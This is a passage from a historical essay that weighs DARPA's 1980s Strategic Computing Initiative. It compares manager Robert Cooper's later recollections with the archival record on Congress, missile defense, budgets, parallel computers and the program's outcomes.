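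Roland and Shiman's explanation, that the two visions never fitted together, accounts for more of what happened. It explains why the applications managers were in trouble from the start, which better record-keeping by Kahn would not have fixed. But a quarrel between people who had left can't be the whole reason their successors also failed. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, several of them after 1985, and none lasted. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI work, wanted a single contractor to put the pieces together. Saul Amarel, who succeeded Kahn, merged the applications office back into the computer office. Amarel's successor, Jack Schwartz, didn't believe that anyone could orchestrate such a program.

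In their final chapter the historians come close to saying this. They grant that Cooper was right about projects like Apollo, where the parts already exist or are within reach. But Strategic Computing needed parts that nobody had invented, and no plan could connect those in advance. They write that "it is hard to see how it might have succeeded." They find Kahn's view of applications more realistic in hindsight, and think the program ended up closer to his idea than to Cooper's. They also suspect that the program was always "a triumph of packaging over substance," but think it probably spent its money as well as any government research program.

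The historians judge that Cooper was very good at getting the money but did little to make the program he had sold manageable. If they are right that no plan could have worked, though, his reorganizations mattered less than their lengthy coverage suggests. Better managers might have found out sooner that the vision software would be late, but they still would not have had the software.

### What reviewers thought

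Reviewers disagreed about how much the leadership mattered. Jonathan Bowen, a professor of computing, largely accepted the historians' account in his Times Higher Education review, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004). He thought the program would never have started without Kahn, and that the conflict between research-led and application-driven work was never really resolved.

John Alic was less satisfied. In his 2003 review for Issues in Science and Technology, *Computer technology*, he found the constantly changing goals inside DARPA's computer office unsettling and complained that the book never gave a plain verdict on the program. The complaint is a little unfair, since Roland and Shiman do say that the program failed for lack of connection, although they are much less direct about Cooper. Alic thought it misleading to call the program a failure. He also pointed out that the armed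 services have little patience for research that isn't tied to a weapon they can foresee. This supports Cooper's view of what he had to promise, though not necessarily the way he ran the program afterward.

The writer Gwern disagrees most sharply, arguing in *ARPA and SCI* that the managers had little to do with the failures. In Gwern's view, expert systems and autonomous robots didn't work because they were too hard or because the computers of the time were too slow, and Roland and Shiman were wrong to organize so much of the story around personalities. Expert systems support this argument because, as Gwern notes, they still did not scale up after faster hardware arrived.

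Gwern is probably right about why the technology failed, and the historians' last chapter is closer to his view than the criticism implies. But the state of the technology doesn't explain why DARPA promised so much by a particular date. Kahn had left the dates off his AI targets in May 1983, and by October, under pressure from Cooper, the plan included them.

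## Cooper's recollections compared with the record

Cooper's motives are hard to verify, but other people witnessed or wrote down many of the things he described to his interviewers. He was more reliable about Congress than about engineering.

### Japan

In 1994 Cooper told Roland and Shiman that he had come to see Japan's Fifth Generation program as no great threat. He thought the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate and had chosen the wrong technical path. He talked up the danger anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said, and he used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress.

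The historians also cite Kahn and Stephen Squires, who ran the program's work on parallel computers, for this low opinion of the Japanese effort. But all three men were speaking after it was clear that Japan had not pulled ahead. Better evidence comes from April 1983, when Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper presumably wouldn't have left that impression if he had been badly frightened.

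The same exchange suggests that Congress was already worried about Japan and that Cooper mostly encouraged the fear. Battista wanted DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million Cooper was requesting to start the program. That June, Edward Feigenbaum, an artificial intelligence researcher whose work DARPA had long funded, gave a House committee a similar warning. *The Fifth Generation*, his book with Pamela McCorduck, argued that Japan was about to take over yet another American invention. The fear mattered, since Losleben, the program manager, later said that Strategic Computing would never have happened without Japan's Fifth Generation project.

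Cooper's two interviews differ on why he went to Japan. In 1994 he said he had gone specifically to collect material for the argument. In 1993 he had told Norberg that the trip was part of a long tour to find out what was worth funding, with stops at the big Japanese companies, the University of Tokyo and the Fifth Generation project. Both reasons may be true, but the 1994 version makes him sound much more calculating.

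If Cooper really doubted the threat, citing it to Congress is harder to excuse than his maneuver with the research budget. The published plan at least hinted at that maneuver, but Congress had no way of knowing that he didn't believe one of his best arguments.

### Missile defense

Cooper said he had named both the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and the Strategic Computing Initiative. He also told Roland and Shiman that he had never expected SDI's technologies to succeed in his lifetime, so he "dumped" as many of DARPA's missile-defense projects on it as he could.

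Cooper's skepticism about SDI is believable. He had spent years on laser weapons, and he told Norberg that the early hopes of shooting down missiles with them had involved "probably too much optimism." DeLauer, his boss, shared his doubts, and both men feared that SDI would take money from better programs.

Cooper defended the program in public. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 25 April 1984, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked him about a system that would attack Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. They asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire, and whether anyone could realistically reach the president in that time. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When the senators persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival." Biden replied that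 Cooper had convinced him he didn't want the program "in the hands of a man like you."

Roland and Shiman think Cooper was trying to be a good soldier. That seems right, since an assistant secretary of defense could hardly tell senators that the president's program wouldn't work. But it makes his testimony less useful for checking his later interviews. He was probably more candid about SDI in the interview than in his testimony.

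Cooper's word "dumped" overstates his part in the transfer. The White House gave SDI a separate office because it expected the Pentagon to stifle the program, and that office then collected missile-defense research from several agencies. Cooper was happy to cooperate. The historians put DARPA's contribution at $300 million in one chapter and $400 million in another.

Cooper also transferred gallium arsenide, the fast chip material in the Strategic Computing plan, to SDI in 1984, partly because DARPA had committed itself to an expensive pilot production line with Rockwell. He told Congress that year that moving missile-defense work out of DARPA was one of the most spectacular transitions of technology in the agency's history, but he later regretted including gallium arsenide in the transfer. When he described the Rockwell investment to Norberg as a model for getting technology into the defense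 industry, he did not mention that he had given the work to SDI.

Roland and Shiman found no evidence of a hidden connection between Strategic Computing and SDI, though critics had some grounds for suspecting that the program was a front for missile defense. DARPA announced Strategic Computing to Congress three weeks after Reagan's missile-defense speech, the plan mentioned missile defense as a use for automated systems, and Cooper linked the two programs in testimony. SDI probably did Strategic Computing more harm than good, because Reagan shielded SDI from the deficit cuts of the mid-1980s, so programs like Strategic Computing had to absorb more of them.

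### Companies with "no vision"

Cooper was scathing about the companies he and Kahn visited while planning the program. "They had no vision," he told Roland and Shiman, and no wish to do anything but "plod along." The historians find this hard to explain, because the chip and computer industries were organizing joint research on a large scale at the time:

- In 1979 the Pentagon brought six large contractors, including IBM, Texas Instruments and Honeywell, into a program to develop very fast military chips. It planned to spend $320.5 million over six years.
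- In 1982 forty firms founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation to pay for basic research in universities.
- Also in 1982, William Norris of Control Data called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies and invested $300 million over the next eight years. Three of its four research areas were very close to those of Strategic Computing.

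Roland and Shiman suspect that the companies were unenthusiastic about working with the government, not about research. Many disliked federal red tape, some feared antitrust trouble if they cooperated with competitors, and most wanted results they could sell within three to five years. Cooper told Norberg that IBM and Cray wanted to steer computer design themselves, which fits this explanation better than his complaint that companies lacked vision.

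Companies also submitted bids once funding was available. They accounted for 58 of the 92 proposals DARPA received for new computer architectures and 60 of the 72 for expert systems. This is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since some firms bid on contracts regardless of their interest in the work. Cooper may also have been right about the established manufacturers. Of the six architecture contracts that Squires awarded in 1984, the only one for a promising new approach went to a start-up, Thinking Machines.

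### The Goddard computer

Cooper told Norberg that he got his confidence in parallel computing at NASA's Goddard center. By his account, the center needed a large machine for weather research, and he talked an engineer named David Schaefer into giving up optical computing and building one out of many small processors. Cooper called the machine "a real eye opener" and said that within a year and a half Schaefer had designed the processor, "had it implemented," and more or less settled the architecture and the method of programming.

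Roland and Shiman, relying on Schaefer's own published history, describe a much slower process. In January 1977 a group of engineers persuaded Cooper that they needed such a machine. He approved it within a week, promising to double their staff and quintuple their budget. The request for proposals then took a year to get through NASA's bureaucracy, and the study phase began ten months later. NASA signed a contract to build the computer in December 1979 and received it on 2 May 1983, more than six years after Cooper's approval.

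Cooper may be right that Schaefer's group finished a design in eighteen months. But he left out the years it took to turn the design into a computer, and he remembered persuading the engineers when, according to the other account, they persuaded him. The difference matters because Cooper used this experience to justify emphasizing parallel machines more than Kahn might have. The machine Cooper cited to show how easily one could be built was still unfinished when Kahn wrote his first draft in 1982.

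DARPA did achieve roughly the speed Cooper remembered at least once. Bolt, Beranek and Newman started enlarging its Butterfly computer from ten processors to 128 in October 1983 and installed the first full-size machine sixteen months later, in February 1985, although DARPA had been funding the Butterfly since 1977.

### The 1984 budget

Cooper's scheme for supporting the universities implied that 30 or 40 percent of the new money would go to basic research. The obvious place to look for it is the budget for fiscal year 1984, the program's first full year, which came to $49.1 million. Roland and Shiman give the division in percentages, which work out as follows:

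| Part of the program | Share | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | 29.8% | 14.6 |
| Architecture | 19.1% | 9.4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 13.0% | 6.4 |
| Infrastructure | 23.4% | 11.5 |
| Applications | 14.7% | 7.2 |

The first three rows together make up the technology base, which received 61.9 percent, or about $30.4 million. The breakdown by recipient was 48.4 percent to industry ($23.8 million), 43 percent to universities ($21.1 million) and 8.6 percent to government or private laboratories ($4.2 million).

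It would be easy to take the universities' 43 percent and conclude that Cooper had more than kept his promise. But none of these figures measures basic research:

- The technology base included manufacturing. Most of the microelectronics money went to pilot production lines for gallium arsenide.
- Infrastructure served people doing basic and applied work alike.
- Universities also did development. Carnegie Mellon, for example, was building a prototype computer called Warp to process images and radar signals.
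- Companies also did research. The only expert systems contract of 1984 went to General Electric, for work on how a program should reason when it is unsure of the facts. That is about as basic as anything in the program.

To test Cooper's claim properly, someone would have to go through the year's 39 research contracts and judge how open-ended each one was.

Universities got well above the 25 to 30 percent that Kahn had proposed for them in May 1983, and the military systems used to sell the program got less than 15 percent. Both facts fit Cooper's account, but they also fit the historians' simpler explanation that DARPA first funded work already under way and that the applications needed more planning before they could use much money. The applications' share was due to rise later, so figures from a single early year can't settle which explanation is right.

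Cooper testified that $6.13 million went into the program in fiscal 1983, but the payment lists that the Pentagon later sent Roland show only one payment before 1984, of $601,984 to Columbia University.

### Was the money wasted?

Cooper thought not when he spoke to Norberg, about two months after the program ended in June 1993.

Parallel computers are the best evidence for his view. DARPA helped pay for the Connection Machine, which linked as many as 65,536 very simple processors. Danny Hillis of MIT designed it, and Thinking Machines built it. According to Roland and Shiman, the company claimed a speed record in March 1991 of 5.2 gigaflops, or 5.2 billion arithmetic operations per second. Two months later, an Intel machine also developed with DARPA money reached 8.6 gigaflops. The Navy used a 31-processor AT&T computer on a submarine at sea, where it calculated targets' movements more than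 six times as fast as other approaches.

The historians count these advances as the program's most visible success, but they fell well short of the 1983 plan, which expected signal processors to reach 1,000 gigaflops by 1992. The machines were also very hard to program. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, criticized DARPA for emphasizing hardware when the software was "too primitive" to make such computers useful. Many problems in artificial intelligence did not divide easily among thousands of processors, so the new computers did little for the intelligent systems that were supposed to need them. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

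Expert systems, Cooper's favorite example, had a mixed record. DARPA wanted an adaptable, general-purpose system, but researchers never succeeded in combining its parts. Programs built for one job did better. The Navy used two for planning and analysis, and the military used another, DART, to plan transport loading for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified all the program's spending on artificial intelligence, but they give no figures, and an agency has an interest in repeating such a claim.

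DARPA canceled the autonomous land vehicle, mainly because the vision software could not reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture of the scene. Carnegie Mellon continued the work with a series of research vehicles called NavLab. By 2002 these were far better than any self-driving vehicle of 1983, but none could make the long cross-country trip promised in the plan. NavLab III ran on an ordinary laptop that Strategic Computing had not developed, although the program's planners had expected the vehicle to prompt the design of new computers.

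Speech recognition went better. By the fall of 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, at close to the speed of speech. Dragon Dictate handled 30,000 words at 30 words per minute once it had adapted to its user. Roland and Shiman conclude that speech recognition met or exceeded the goals of 1983. This seems generous, because by their own account the systems of 1990 could not cope with noisy, stressful settings, and a fighter cockpit is one. By 1990 the program was aiming for 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993, half the office vocabulary in Kahn's May 1983 draft.

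Cooper let Norberg count networking among the program's successes, which was probably too generous. Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's networking research, had turned down Strategic Computing money because he already had enough and feared that a billion-dollar program would attract scrutiny. Networking became part of the program only in the late 1980s. Strategic Computing therefore deserves little of the credit for the Internet, which is a success for DARPA and for Kahn personally.

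### Kendall Square Research

Cooper's other example was Kendall Square Research, the supercomputer company on whose board he sat. He told Norberg that about fifteen people there were producing a completely new supercomputer every eighteen months, and that design software funded by Strategic Computing made this possible. He said a single microprocessor used to take fifty people four years.

Within months, the company was in serious trouble. It admitted that more than half of the revenue it had reported for 1993 was not legitimate. It had reported $24.7 million for the first six months but, according to the trade news outlet Tech Monitor, now expected only about $10.6 million for the first nine. The six-month profit of $1.3 million became a substantial loss. The company also cut its 1992 product revenue from $20.5 million to $16.3 million, and Tech Monitor reported that it fired its sales chief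 and chief financial officer. New auditors doubted that it could stay in business. It eventually stopped making and selling its computers and, Tech Monitor reported, planned to cut its staff from about 180 to about 50.

In April 1996 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and three former executives, alleging that they had violated the antifraud and reporting laws (*Complaint Against Kendall Square Research Corp*, 1996). Cooper was not a defendant. The SEC said the company had booked sales that depended on conditions the customers might never meet, and that the three executives had sold stock while they knew the company's true finances. Henry Burkhardt, the founder, settled and, according to Tech Monitor, accepted a ten-year ban from running public companies and penalties of $1.1 million.

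None of this refutes what Cooper said about the engineering. Kurzweil Technologies' *Case Study* credits the two Kendall Square computers with new ways of connecting many small processors. Kendall Square's creditors had hired Kurzweil Technologies to help dispose of the company's technology, and the firm was trying to find buyers for the patents, so it had reason to praise the computers. Still, the computers did exist and run.

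The company is still a poor example of success. Norberg had just suggested that a commercial product succeeds if people buy it at a reasonable price, and not enough people bought its computers. Many of its customers were universities and research institutions, which the SEC noted depended on others for funding. Thinking Machines had a similar weakness, since some observers thought DARPA's support had sheltered it from the market for too long. Strategic Computing helped companies build parallel computers before enough customers could pay for them.

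### What arrived later

Much of what the 1983 plan promised now exists. In 2026 computers transcribe ordinary speech, converse in English and drive passengers through city traffic without a human driver. The program deserves some credit, but probably not a large share.

The plan's technical approach was mostly different from that of today's artificial intelligence. It relied heavily on the hand-written rules of expert systems, whereas today's systems learn from enormous quantities of examples. In June 1983 Cooper told Congress that existing supercomputers were made for "number crunching," which the military had little use for, and that artificial intelligence needed machines designed to handle symbols. Today's systems depend on number crunching instead. The plan was right that artificial intelligence would need huge numbers of processors working in parallel, but the chips that first made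 this cheap came from the computer graphics market.

The program's clearest contribution may be a fairly modest one, a common test for speech systems. Charles Wayne, who took over the program's speech work in 1988, assembled a standard library of recorded speech and had the competing research groups test their systems on the same samples at annual meetings. Researchers still compare speech systems in much this way.
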